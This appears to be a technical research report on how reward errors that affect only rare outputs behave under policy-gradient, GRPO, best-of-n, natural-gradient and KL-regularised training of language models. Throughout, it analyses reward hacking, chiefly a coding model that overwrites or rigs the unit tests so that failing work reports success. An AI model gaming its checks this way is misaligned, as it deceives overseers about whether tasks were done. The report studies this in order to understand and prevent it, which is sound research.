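# Reward errors on rare outputs: when training ignores them and when they matter

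## What does it mean for a reward to be wrong only on rare outputs?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or a person scores it with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers use this method to make language models better at mathematics, programming and conversation. The reward is nearly always an approximation of what the developers want. For example, a set of tests can miss a bug, and a model trained to imitate human ratings can rate a bad answer highly. Errors on common outputs tend to show up quickly. An error on outputs that the model almost never produces can have no visible effect for a whole training run, or it can end up determining what the model learns.

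### One exploit in a million

Suppose a language model writes a program for a given task and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. Unit tests are short automatic checks that run the program on known inputs and compare the results with known answers. The model solves the task in one attempt out of five and fails in nearly all the others. Once in a million attempts, it writes a few lines that replace the test procedure with one that always reports success, so it receives a reward of 1 without solving the task.

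The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A *rollout* is one output that the trainer samples from the policy. The *true reward* is the score that would express exactly what the designers want, and it is usually unavailable in training. The *proxy reward* is the score that training actually uses, here the test result. A *reward error* is a difference between the two. Code training has many reward errors because, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes, unit tests are inherently incomplete. An *exploit* is an output with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, such as the lines that replace the tests, which have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy produces exploits instead of the intended behaviour.

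Training is meant to raise the average proxy reward over prompts and rollouts. *Policy gradient* methods, the usual choice for language models, repeatedly calculate which small change in the model's parameters would raise that average, then apply it. An output's effect on the update depends on its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward on that prompt. The average in the example is 0.2, so a passing program has an advantage of +0.8 and a failing one has −0.2. The exploit also has an advantage of +0.8, so the update doesn't distinguish it from an honest solution.

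*KL divergence* measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A policy that goes from one exploit in a million rollouts to nothing but exploits has moved 13.8 nats. If it goes to exploits in half of all rollouts, and its other outputs keep their proportions, it has moved about 6.2 nats (both figures are this report's own arithmetic). Trainers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that this penalty can limit reward hacking but does not correct the errors in the reward.

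Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran experiments much like this example in *SimHack*. They trained small models on 992 programming problems. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own. A program got full reward if it passed either the real tests or the model's substitute. In another of their environments, the check covered only the examples printed in the prompt, and one rollout returned the right answers for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other grid.

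In their data, a program that solves the problem and also installs a rigged test function counts as a hack. The reward for that program is right if the designers want only a correct program, but too high if they also want the tests left alone. Whether there is an error at all, rare or common, therefore depends on what the true reward includes.

### The setting in symbols

Shang and colleagues consider a fixed prompt for which the proxy reward and the true reward agree on every output except those in some set Z. The initial probability of Z, written p0, is the total probability that the starting policy gives to outputs in Z. The largest difference between the two rewards on any output in Z is written Δ. In the running example, Z contains the test-replacing programs, p0 is one in a million, and Δ is 1.

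Only outputs in Z contribute to the difference between the policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward, so that difference cannot exceed the current probability of Z multiplied by Δ. This bound is one millionth at the start of training, too small to notice on a chart, but one half for a policy that produces the exploit half the time, even though the reward error is the same. The error's effect therefore depends on whether the probability of Z grows. Shang and colleagues prove that under policy gradient, with some simplifying assumptions, a small enough p0 keeps that probability low for a given stretch of training.

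The clean division into Z and the rest is an idealisation, since many reward errors are not rare. In a sample of 50 problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) lists four whose original tests had false-positive rates above 5 per cent, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes. A policy prone to writing such programs will produce them in its first few batches, so p0 offers almost no protection. The idealisation isolates the case in which the reward looks right on every output anyone is likely to see.

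### Three ways of being rare

"One in a million" can describe quite different situations, and they do not behave alike.

In the simplest case, the reward is wrong on a single unlikely output, one exact string of code. This case is seldom the interesting one, because an exploit can usually take many forms, such as different variable names, different comments, or a different way of reporting success. For example, ten thousand variants, each with a probability of one in ten billion, have a total probability of one in a million. Z is then the whole family of variants, which is still unlikely, and p0 is its total probability. Searching for one known string would greatly underestimate p0. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for harmful answers. The probability of one specified sentence is easy to compute, but it may be a poor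 guide to the probability that a sampled answer contains useful instructions in any wording.

An output can also be common, but only on a rare prompt. Suppose one task in 100,000 has a faulty test set-up, and the model exploits the fault in one attempt out of ten. The rate over all tasks is again one in a million, but p0 on the faulty task is 0.1, so a sample of 16 rollouts will contain one or two exploits on average. Because advantage compares outputs on the same prompt, training reinforces these exploits at full strength whenever the task appears. A small overall rate therefore does not show that p0 is small on the prompts where the reward is wrong.

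Another weakness of rare prompts is that their rarity depends on the distribution of prompts, not the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a model can do well on average over its training distribution and still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs. They also note that a change in the distribution can make those inputs much more likely, especially if an adversary chooses the change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which is an average and so gives rare inputs very little weight. Jones and colleagues find that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to get a bad answer, which an average over queries hides.

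All of these probabilities are hard to measure. Wu and Hilton explain that with n samples, an event whose probability is well below 1/n almost always gets an estimate of zero, which cannot distinguish one in ten billion from something far rarer. Deng and colleagues drew 256 or 1,024 samples per prompt to estimate how often their models exploited each loophole before training. A search of 1,024 samples would find the running example's exploit only about once in a thousand searches (the report's own arithmetic). Their simulator has to replace estimates of zero with a small positive number before it can calculate anything. Wu and Hilton, working with toy models of one to four layers, used about four billion samples to establish reference values for events between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Drawing that many samples is impractical for a large model that writes whole programs. In practice,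 we have only an upper bound on p0, from a search that found nothing.

### Overpaid and underpaid outputs

A reward can be too high, when the tests pass a wrong program, or too low, when they reject a correct one. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, describe how sparse tests let wrong programs pass and how tests written by a language model reject correct ones, for instance when a test input violates the terms of the problem. Fixing one kind of error can create the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports a problem on which additional tests caught a wrong program, but their inputs were so slow to process that most correct solutions timed out and failed too.

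A reward error on a rare output is dangerous almost entirely when the reward is too high. In the earlier example, the policy's average reward is 0.2. When training samples the exploit, its advantage is +0.8, and the update makes it more likely, so the error can reinforce itself. When training samples a rare but correct program that the tests wrongly reject, the advantage is −0.2, and the program becomes even less likely, so the error tends to occur less often. Too low a reward does the most harm when the rejected output was the best one available, since the policy then loses the chance to learn it. But Shang and colleagues show that under-rewarding a mediocre output can speed up learning by keeping the policy from settling on it.

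### Why errors gather where nobody has looked

The errors that remain in a carefully built reward are likely to concern rare outputs, because people correct the errors they see. Suppose that reviewers read 10,000 outputs and fix the reward each time they spot a mistake. An error that occurs once in a thousand outputs has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping them, while one that occurs once in a million has a 99 per cent chance. This generously assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read, but rarer errors would still be more likely to escape if they missed some.

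Test suites are a good example. Zhang and colleagues strengthen a test suite by asking a language model for faulty programs and then looking for tests that those programs fail. They keep a faulty program only if it passes some of the original tests and fails others. This filter is sensible for finding near misses, but it also discards exploits, which are wrong programs that pass *every* original test, as though they were correct. The new tests may still catch an exploit, but none will have been designed to do so.

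The evidence is more mixed for reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences from a fixed set of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, identical except for their random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out data from the training distribution were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 candidate answers, their picks differed more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks. Reinforcement learning on summaries increased the disagreement. When two reward models disagree about a ranking, at least one must be wrong, so errors do become more common as the policy's outputs move away from those covered by the comparisons.

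The description "wrong only on rare outputs" fits a well-tested unit-test reward better than a learned one. In the same experiments, the largest reward model was only about 71 per cent accurate even on familiar summaries, so many errors, or at least many disagreements with human raters, were on ordinary outputs. The comparisons used to train a reward model also generally come from a policy other than the one being trained, so an output can be unlike the reward model's training data but common for the policy.

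Even an obvious error can go unnoticed. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare answers with a reference solution. They discovered only after a training run had collapsed into producing replies such as the bare word "Solution" that the model accepted them.

### Older statements of the problem

The general worry is much older than language models. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this happens. The relevant one here is *extremal* Goodhart, where situations in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary situations in which people saw the proxy and goal go together. The proxy can fail in these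 situations because it was a simplification that was accurate enough only in the observed range, or because its relationship to the goal changes outside that range, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed.

Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, comes closest to this subject. It notes that very high proxy values are rare in nature, so the true value can be poor in all of those cases with little effect on the overall correlation. Similarly, in the running example, the correlation between test result and true reward under the starting policy is 0.999997 (the report's own arithmetic). The example doesn't fit extremal Goodhart perfectly, because the exploit is extreme only in how improbable it is. Its reward is 1, the same as an honest solution's.

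Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, while its owner values all rooms equally. The robot's reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner's ranks them the other way. If every possible policy is in play, a pair is unhackable only when one of the rewards is constant or when both rank all policies alike. The coding example is hackable because a policy that always replaces the tests scores higher than the honest one on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

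*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this is too restrictive and proposes a definition based on a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A proxy with a rare exploit can also meet this definition, because the exploit barely affects the correlation but the policy that maximizes the proxy may still use it.

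Neither definition depends on how long training would take to get from the starting policy to the bad one, or whether it would get there at all. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work to establish when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. For errors on rare outputs, we still need to know when a small p0 stops protecting the policy from the exploit, and whether staying rare makes the exploit safe in a model that may answer billions of queries.

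## Why can policy-gradient training leave a rare exploit alone?

Policy-gradient training can leave a rare exploit alone for two reasons. The first is that training may never sample it. If a model writes the test-replacing program once in a million attempts and the trainer samples a hundred thousand programs, the exploit will probably not appear, so the reward can't reinforce it. The second is the way a model turns its parameters into probabilities. Shang and colleagues prove that, because of this, a sufficiently rare exploit has almost no effect for a time even if every update takes account of every possible output, including those never sampled.

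### A simple policy and exact gradients

The proof concerns a single prompt with a finite set of possible outputs. Each output y has a fixed list of numbers, its *feature vector* φ(y), and the policy has a parameter vector θ of the same length. The inner product of the two is the output's *logit*, a score that can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

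π(y) = exp(⟨φ(y), θ⟩) / Σ_z exp(⟨φ(z), θ⟩)

This is a *linear softmax policy*. If one logit rises by 1 while the others stay fixed, the odds of that output are multiplied by about 2.7. The logits of outputs with similar features tend to move together. If all the feature vectors are at right angles to each other, an update to one output's logit leaves every other logit unchanged. Language models also use a softmax, but they apply it to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a neural network calculates the logits.

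Shang and colleagues use *gradient flow* as the training algorithm, which is the limit of policy gradient as the step size shrinks to zero. The parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average proxy reward fastest. Time corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so 100 units of time would take 10,000 steps of size 0.01. The gradient is exact, meaning it is computed from the probabilities of all outputs instead of estimated from rollouts.

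### Probability times advantage

Proposition 1 in the paper gives the speed at which an output's logit changes:

π(y)·A(y)·‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{z≠y} π(z)·A(z)·⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here A is the advantage and ‖φ(y)‖ is the length of the feature vector. The first term is the output's own contribution, which is its probability times its advantage times the squared length of its feature vector. In the running example, a fifth of programs pass honestly and one in a million replaces the tests. For simplicity, we treat the honest solutions as a single output and assume all feature vectors have length 1. The honest solution then pushes up its own logit at a speed of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The exploit has the same advantage but pushes up its own logit at a speed of only 0.000001 × 0.8 = 0.0000008, or 200,000 times more slowly (the report's own arithmetic).

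The second term sums the contributions of all the other outputs. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how much z and y have in common. If z is common, has a positive advantage and shares features with the exploit, it raises the exploit's logit too, and the exploit's rarity does not weaken this effect. If z has similar features but a negative advantage, it lowers the exploit's logit. What happens to a rare output therefore depends on both terms, although the first term alone determines how much the *reward error* on that output can contribute.

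Rarity slows growth a second time when the change in logit becomes a change in probability. An output's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between its logit's rate of change and the average rate for all logits. Without shared features, the exploit's contribution to its own growth is therefore proportional to the *square* of its probability. One factor comes from the exploit's small weight in the gradient, and the other from the small amount of probability that a given rise in its logit adds. An exploit that is a thousand times rarer contributes a million times less to its own growth.

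### How long the two rewards give the same policy

Shang and colleagues measure how much the error matters by comparing two training runs that start from the same policy. One run maximizes the proxy reward and the other maximizes the true reward, and the two rewards differ only on the set Z. They compare the policies by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. At a distance of 0.01, no set of outputs is more than one percentage point more likely under one policy than under the other.

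Proposition 2 then gives a condition on the initial probability of Z. Choose a time T and a tolerance ε. If

p0 ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

the two policies stay within total variation distance ε of each other from the start of training until T. Δ is again the largest difference between the two rewards, and B is the length of the longest feature vector. Exploits are themselves a set of outputs, so their probability under the proxy-trained policy cannot exceed their probability under the other policy by more than ε during this time.

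The proof first bounds how quickly the probability of Z can grow. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so advantages are at most 2 in absolute value, while inner products of features are at most B². Proposition 1 then implies that no logit can change faster than 2B². An output's log-probability changes at the rate of its own logit minus the average rate across logits, so it changes no faster than 4B². By time T, the probability of Z has therefore grown by a factor of at most exp(4B²T), whichever reward the trainer uses.

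The next step is to compare the gradients of the two rewards at the same policy. Outputs outside Z have the same reward in both cases, so they add nothing to the difference between the gradients. Each output in Z contributes in proportion to its probability. The difference is at most 2BΔ times the current probability of Z, and the first step showed that this probability stays small.

Once the two runs have slightly different parameters, their gradients would differ even if both used the same reward, so the gap between them may grow. For this kind of policy, an early gap grows by a factor of at most exp(6B²T). This factor and the factor exp(4B²T) for the growth of Z together account for the 10 in the condition on p0. Finally, the total variation distance between the two policies is at most B times the distance between their parameter vectors, so a bound on the parameter gap also bounds the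 gap in probabilities.

None of these steps involves sampling, so a trainer with enough computing power to average over all possible programs would get the same result. Larger batches of rollouts therefore don't by themselves remove this protection. They bring each update closer to the exact gradient, which includes the exploit but weights it by its probability, so an exploit with a probability of one in a million still has a weight of one in a million.

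### Benign until when?

Shang and colleagues use the proposition as part of a wider classification of reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, depending on how each error affects the increase in true reward during training.

An error is harmful if it gives a bad output a higher proxy reward than the best output, because maximizing the proxy can then lead to reward hacking. An error can also be harmful if it gives a bad output a middling proxy reward and that output is initially more likely than the best one, since the policy may stall while still favoring that output. Some errors are beneficial, such as under-rewarding mediocre outputs, which is the subject of the paper's Theorem 1.

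Two kinds of reward error are benign. In the first, an output's incorrect proxy reward is below the policy's initial average. The average proxy reward never falls under gradient flow, so the output's advantage stays negative, and its probability usually won't rise unless it shares features with well-rewarded outputs. This error can still do harm if the output was the best available. The second kind is an error on outputs that are improbable under the starting policy, and Proposition 2 justifies calling it benign.

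An exploit can belong to a harmful kind and a benign kind at once. If the test-replacing program scored higher than any honest solution, its reward would make the error harmful, but its initial probability would make it benign. Proposition 2 guarantees a negligible effect only up to time T. For any fixed p0 above zero, that guarantee eventually ends, and the proposition doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Shang and colleagues summarise the second benign kind as an error that negligibly affects the *outcome* of policy gradient. This is stronger than what they prove because it omits the time limit, so "benign until T" would be a more accurate label.

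This objection doesn't undermine their broader point that the same reward error can fall into different categories depending on the initial policy and the learning algorithm. So comparing the proxy reward with the true reward isn't enough to tell whether an error is benign.

### A case with two outputs

A case with only two outputs can be solved exactly, and it shows what happens after the guarantee ends. The calculation is this report's own. Suppose the two outputs have feature vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The exploit has probability p and a proxy reward of 1. The other output represents everything else and has a reward of 0. The average reward is then p, so the exploit has an advantage of 1 − p and the other output has an advantage of −p.

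By Proposition 1, the exploit's logit rises at a speed of p(1−p) and the other logit falls at the same speed. The difference between them therefore grows at 2p(1−p). In a softmax with two outputs, p changes at p(1−p) times the speed of that difference, so

dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)².

Integrating this from p0 to one half gives the waiting time exactly:

t = ½ · [1/p0 + 2·ln((1−p0)/p0) − 1/(1−p0)].

When p0 is small, the first term dominates and the waiting time is about 1/(2p0). The wait is 506 units for an exploit with a starting probability of one in a thousand, and about 500,000 for one that starts at one in a million.

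Nearly all of that time passes while the exploit is rare. In the one-in-a-million case, about 499,500 of the 500,000 units pass before the probability reaches one in a thousand. Rising from 1 per cent to 50 per cent then takes only 54 units, of which the climb from 10 per cent to 50 per cent takes fewer than 7. A chart of the exploit's frequency would look flat at zero for almost the whole run and then rise sharply, even though neither the reward nor the training method had changed.

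To compare this with Proposition 2, we set the exploit's true reward to −1, which gives Δ its largest possible value, 2. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the guaranteed time is T = ln(2ε/(Δp0))/(10B²).

| Initial probability p0 | Time until the exploit reaches one half | Time guaranteed by Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 0.23 |
| 1 in a million | about 500,000 | 0.92 |
| 1 in a billion | about 500 million | 1.61 |

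The columns measure slightly different events, because the guarantee concerns a distance of 0.01 rather than a probability of one half, but this makes little difference. In the one-in-a-million case, the policies trained on the two rewards would stay within 0.01 of each other until about 50 units before the exploit reached a probability of one half. The guarantee covers the first 0.92 units of this period, which lasts about 500,000 units.

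Shang and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight. It is conservative because the limit on the growth of Z has to hold for any feature vectors, including ones that let common outputs raise the exploit's logit. At the maximum rate this limit allows, an exploit's probability would rise from one in a million to one half in about 3.3 units of time. In the two-output case, common outputs do not raise the exploit's logit, and the exploit's probability initially grows by only two parts in a million per unit of time.

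The two columns also depend on p0 very differently. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer multiplies the wait in the two-output case by about a thousand but adds only 0.69 units to the guarantee. Even a developer who knew p0 exactly would not know which column was the better guide, because that depends on what the exploit shares with the outputs that training already reinforces.

### From the linear policy to a language model

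The assumptions behind Proposition 2 exclude much ordinary training. Shang and colleagues list three simplifications: a linear softmax policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. The proof also requires bounded rewards.

The bounded-reward condition is the easiest of these to satisfy, since a test that returns 0 or 1 meets it automatically. But if the reward were an open-ended score, such as points in a game, and the exploit could earn a million points, its probability times its advantage would be about 1 at the start of training, even at a p0 of one in a million (the report's own arithmetic). A large enough error can therefore offset its rarity. Dividing all rewards by a million would bring the score into the permitted range, but it would also slow all other learning by the same factor.

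The restriction to a single prompt is more serious. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on one task can change the probability of an exploit on another. If a faulty task rewards replacing the tests, and the model already attempts this fairly often there, training on that task could make the exploit more likely on tasks where it had been extremely rare. Proposition 2 does not model this effect, and Shang and colleagues leave the interaction of reward errors across prompts to future work.

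Earlier work on training signals that are too weak gives some evidence that the mechanism also operates in neural networks. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that a prompt's expected gradient is small when the rewards of its outputs have a small standard deviation under the current policy. Their result applies to models that generate text token by token, and it doesn't assume that the logits are linear. The size of the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the outputs and on how sensitive the network's logits are to its parameters.

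This applies to a task that every ordinary program fails and only the exploit passes. If the exploit's probability is one in a million, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.001, and the factor in the bound is 0.01 (the report's own arithmetic). As in Proposition 2, the effect comes from combining expected reward with a softmax. It also occurs in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't remove the effect, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes a tiny share of that.

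In experiments on seven text-generation datasets with the older models GPT-2 and T5-base, the same researchers found three datasets with many prompts of this kind, whose rewards were low on average and hardly varied. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. On a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning and 0.05 when the models learned by imitating reference answers. Learning was still extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause, which agrees with the point about exact gradients that a lack of samples is not the whole problem.

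*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly when the reward variance is low enough, because the higher derivatives of the training objective are small as well. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of the order of the variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. A variance of one in a million gives a factor of 100, before constants that depend on the network. The result holds for any differentiable network that generates text through a softmax, but it also assumes exact gradients.

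These two results are useful only when little besides the exploit makes the reward vary. In the running example, a fifth of the programs pass honestly, so the variance is 0.16 whether or not the exploit exists. The gradient is then large, and the results give no reason to expect slow learning. Proposition 2 covers a rare exploit among ordinary successes, but only for a linear policy. None of the three theorems covers the case that matters most in practice, a neural network that often succeeds honestly and very rarely uses the exploit.

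Shang and colleagues train language models with sampled gradients and find effects that fit other parts of the theory. But they do not plant an exploit and vary its initial probability in any of the main-text experiments, so their results do not fill this gap. In their tests of reward models, giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently improve predictions of how training would turn out.

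### What changes when training uses samples

In real training, an update reflects only the outputs that were sampled. Suppose each step uses 512 rollouts and each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the exploit. The median wait for its first appearance is about 1,350 steps, and the mean is about 1,950. A run of 1,000 steps has roughly a 40 per cent chance of sampling it at least once. If the chance per rollout is one in a billion, the median wait is about 1.35 million steps. These figures are this report's own calculations, and they assume that training on other outputs does not change the exploit's probability.

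Until the exploit appears in a batch, the updates are identical to those the true reward would have produced. When it does appear, it has a weight of 1/512 in that batch, compared with one millionth in the exact gradient. If we ignore any normalisation of the rewards, the sampled and exact gradients agree on average, because a weight of 1/512 once in about 1,950 steps averages to one millionth per step.

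Many trainers make those pieces even larger. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method, draws a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives the result of this division for rewards of 0 or 1.

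If k of the G rollouts in a group succeed, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* gives each success an advantage of √((G−k)/k). A lone success therefore has an advantage of √(G−1), which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64 (this report's calculation).

The exact advantage of a lone success depends on how the method handles the standard deviation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G−1 instead of G, so the advantage is slightly smaller, at (G−1)/√G, or 3.75 in a group of 16. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out the standard deviation because dividing by it inflates the advantage of rare successes. A lone success among 16 rollouts then has an advantage of only 0.94. Without the division, that is still close to the largest value possible with rewards of 0 or 1, so the first push is not small under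 either method.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes how the same formula gives a large advantage to a rollout that sometimes reaches a correct answer by luck rather than sound reasoning, because successes are scarce in its group. A program that replaces the tests gets a large advantage for the same reason.

An exploit's advantage depends on how rare *success* is in the group, not on how rare the exploit is. In the running example, a group of 16 contains about three honest solutions on average. If a group contains three honest solutions and one exploit, four rollouts pass and each has an advantage of √(12/4), or about 1.7. The exploit's advantage reaches √(G−1) only when every other rollout fails, which happens mainly on tasks that the model can't solve. Such tasks can be common. *Max Out GRPO Signal* reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of a set of hard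 problems within 16 attempts.

On these tasks, there are also no other successes to compete with the exploit. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains that when every rollout in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the first success is an exploit, all of the training signal from that prompt comes from it. Because the group's advantages sum to zero, the exploit's positive advantage is as large as the negative advantages of all 15 failures combined.

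Sampling a rare exploit once produces only one update, even if that update is large. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* shows that an update based on a single success is noisy, since there are no other successes to average with it. The update reinforces everything in the sampled program, including its variable names and comments, and it makes other versions of the exploit more likely only to the extent that the network treats them as similar.

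A single update usually doesn't make a rare output common either, because raising its logit multiplies a very small probability. Suppose that each appearance doubles the exploit's probability. With 512 rollouts a step and a p0 of one in a million, the exploit would need about 11 appearances before it occurred once a step on average. The wait between appearances would shorten each time, and the total would be roughly 3,900 steps, half of them before the first appearance. If each appearance raised the probability by only 10 per cent, reaching the same rate would take about 80 appearances and 21,500 steps (the report's own arithmetic). Rarity therefore delays the first update that reinforces the exploit but doesn't make that update small, and the remaining delay depends on how much each such update changes the policy.

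## Which kinds of optimisation reach rare outputs soonest?

Policy gradient is slow to make a rare exploit more common because its update weights each output by that output's probability. This weighting comes from the training method rather than the reward error, and some other methods of optimising the same reward don't use it.

Suppose the model can't solve a task honestly, so only the exploit gets a reward of 1 and every other output gets 0. This is the two-output case from the previous section, where ordinary policy gradient took about 1/(2p0) units of time to raise the exploit's probability to one half. The calculations below are this report's own unless the text names a source.

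### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model at all. The model writes n outputs for a prompt, the proxy reward scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Here it returns the exploit whenever at least one of the n outputs is an exploit, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p0)ⁿ.

If an exploit has the highest reward and each sample produces it with probability p0, best-of-n returns it with probability of about n·p0 as long as that product is small. Best-of-16 therefore raises a one-in-a-million chance to about sixteen in a million. The probability reaches one half at n ≈ 0.69/p0, or about 693,000 samples for the same exploit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses an example with five possible outcomes, where the one with the highest reward has a probability of one in 10,000. Best-of-n would need about 6,900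 samples to return that outcome half the time.

Developers have little reason to go that far, because they get most of the ordinary benefit while the exploit is still rare. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the best of n outputs beats an ordinary output from the same model with probability n/(n+1), assuming no ties. With n = 16, that probability is 94 per cent. Raising n to 1,600 increases it to 99.9 per cent and makes a rare exploit a hundred times more likely.

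The exploit can become much more likely if a trainer teaches the model to imitate the winning outputs and then repeats the procedure. With perfect imitation, five rounds of best-of-16 would have the same effect as one round with n = 16⁵, or about a million, and the exploit's probability would reach 65 per cent. But the model can only imitate winners that the trainer has sampled, and in the first round only about one group of 16 in 62,500 would contain the exploit.

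### Natural policy gradient

Ordinary policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move, while *natural policy gradient* measures it by how far the distribution over outputs moves. The natural version multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the parameters (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

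If every output has its own adjustable logit, the ordinary gradient for output y's logit is π(y)·A(y), its probability times its advantage. Changing a rare output's logit barely changes the distribution, so the Fisher correction allows a much larger step for that logit. The correction in effect divides the gradient by π(y), so a rare exploit's logit rises at a rate of A(y), just as fast as if the exploit were common.

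In the two-output case, the gap between the two logits grows by 1 per unit of time, so the exploit's odds are

p/(1−p) = eᵗ · p0/(1−p0).

They bring an exploit to even odds at t ≈ ln(1/p0), which is 13.8 if its starting probability is one in a million. The probability also climbs more steadily than under ordinary policy gradient. It reaches one in a thousand halfway through that time, whereas ordinary policy gradient takes 99.9 per cent of its total time to get that far.

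*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that these updates are identical to multiplicative weights, an older algorithm that repeatedly multiplies each option's weight by an exponential function of its payoff. Chi and colleagues' convergence guarantee for natural policy gradient contains the logarithm of the number of possible actions. The guarantee assumes that all actions start equally likely, so this logarithm equals ln(1/p0) for each action.

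Researchers normally count this speed as an advantage. Chi and colleagues also describe a result that, on certain problems with many successive decisions, ordinary softmax policy gradient takes a very large number of steps to get reasonably close to the best policy. It needs at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter. They explain intuitively that the method stalls when the probability of the best action is too close to zero. If the highest-scoring action is an exploit, this stall helps keep the policy from learning it, and natural policy gradient removes that protection.

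With sampled rollouts, natural policy gradient can't make an exploit first appear sooner, because an unsampled output has no measured reward. It can, however, make the exploit spread much faster once it has appeared. Suppose an exploit with a probability of one in a million appears once among 512 rollouts, and the step size is 0.01. Natural policy gradient's correction divides the exploit's weight of 1/512 by its probability, which raises its logit by about 19.5. That single update brings the exploit's probability above 99 per cent. Real trainers can't compute the exact correction for a large neural network, and they often limit how far one update can move the policy, so the jump would be less extreme in practice. Even so, the rounds of slow reinforcement that delay a rare exploit after its first appearance are a feature of the ordinary gradient.

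### The optimum of KL-regularised training

The objective of KL-regularised training is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π0, where β sets the strength of the penalty. We can work out which policy maximises this objective without specifying how training would find it.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. This means that r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π0(y)) has the same value for every output y. Rearranging gives

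π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Under the optimal policy, each extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds by exp(1/β). Chi and colleagues give the corresponding formula for entropy regularisation, a related penalty that favours spreading probability evenly. The starting policy is uniform in that case, so it drops out of the formula.

The exploit reaches half of the optimal policy's outputs when the multiplier is about 1/p0, which requires β to fall to 1/ln(1/p0). For an exploit that starts at one in a million, that β is 0.072. The exploit's share rises abruptly around that value, from 2.2 per cent of outputs at β = 0.1 to 99.8 per cent at β = 0.05. If the exploit started at one in a billion, its share at β = 0.05 would still be about a third.

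The formula describes where training would end up if it fully solved the problem, but ordinary policy gradient may take very long to get there. With β = 0.05 and p0 at one in a million, the penalty slightly reduces the push towards the exploit, so the time needed for the exploit to reach a probability of one half rises from about 500,000 units to about 528,000. After 100,000 units, the exploit's probability would have risen only from 1 in a million to roughly 1.25 in a million. A developer watching the training run would see no exploits by then, even though the optimum produces almost nothing else.

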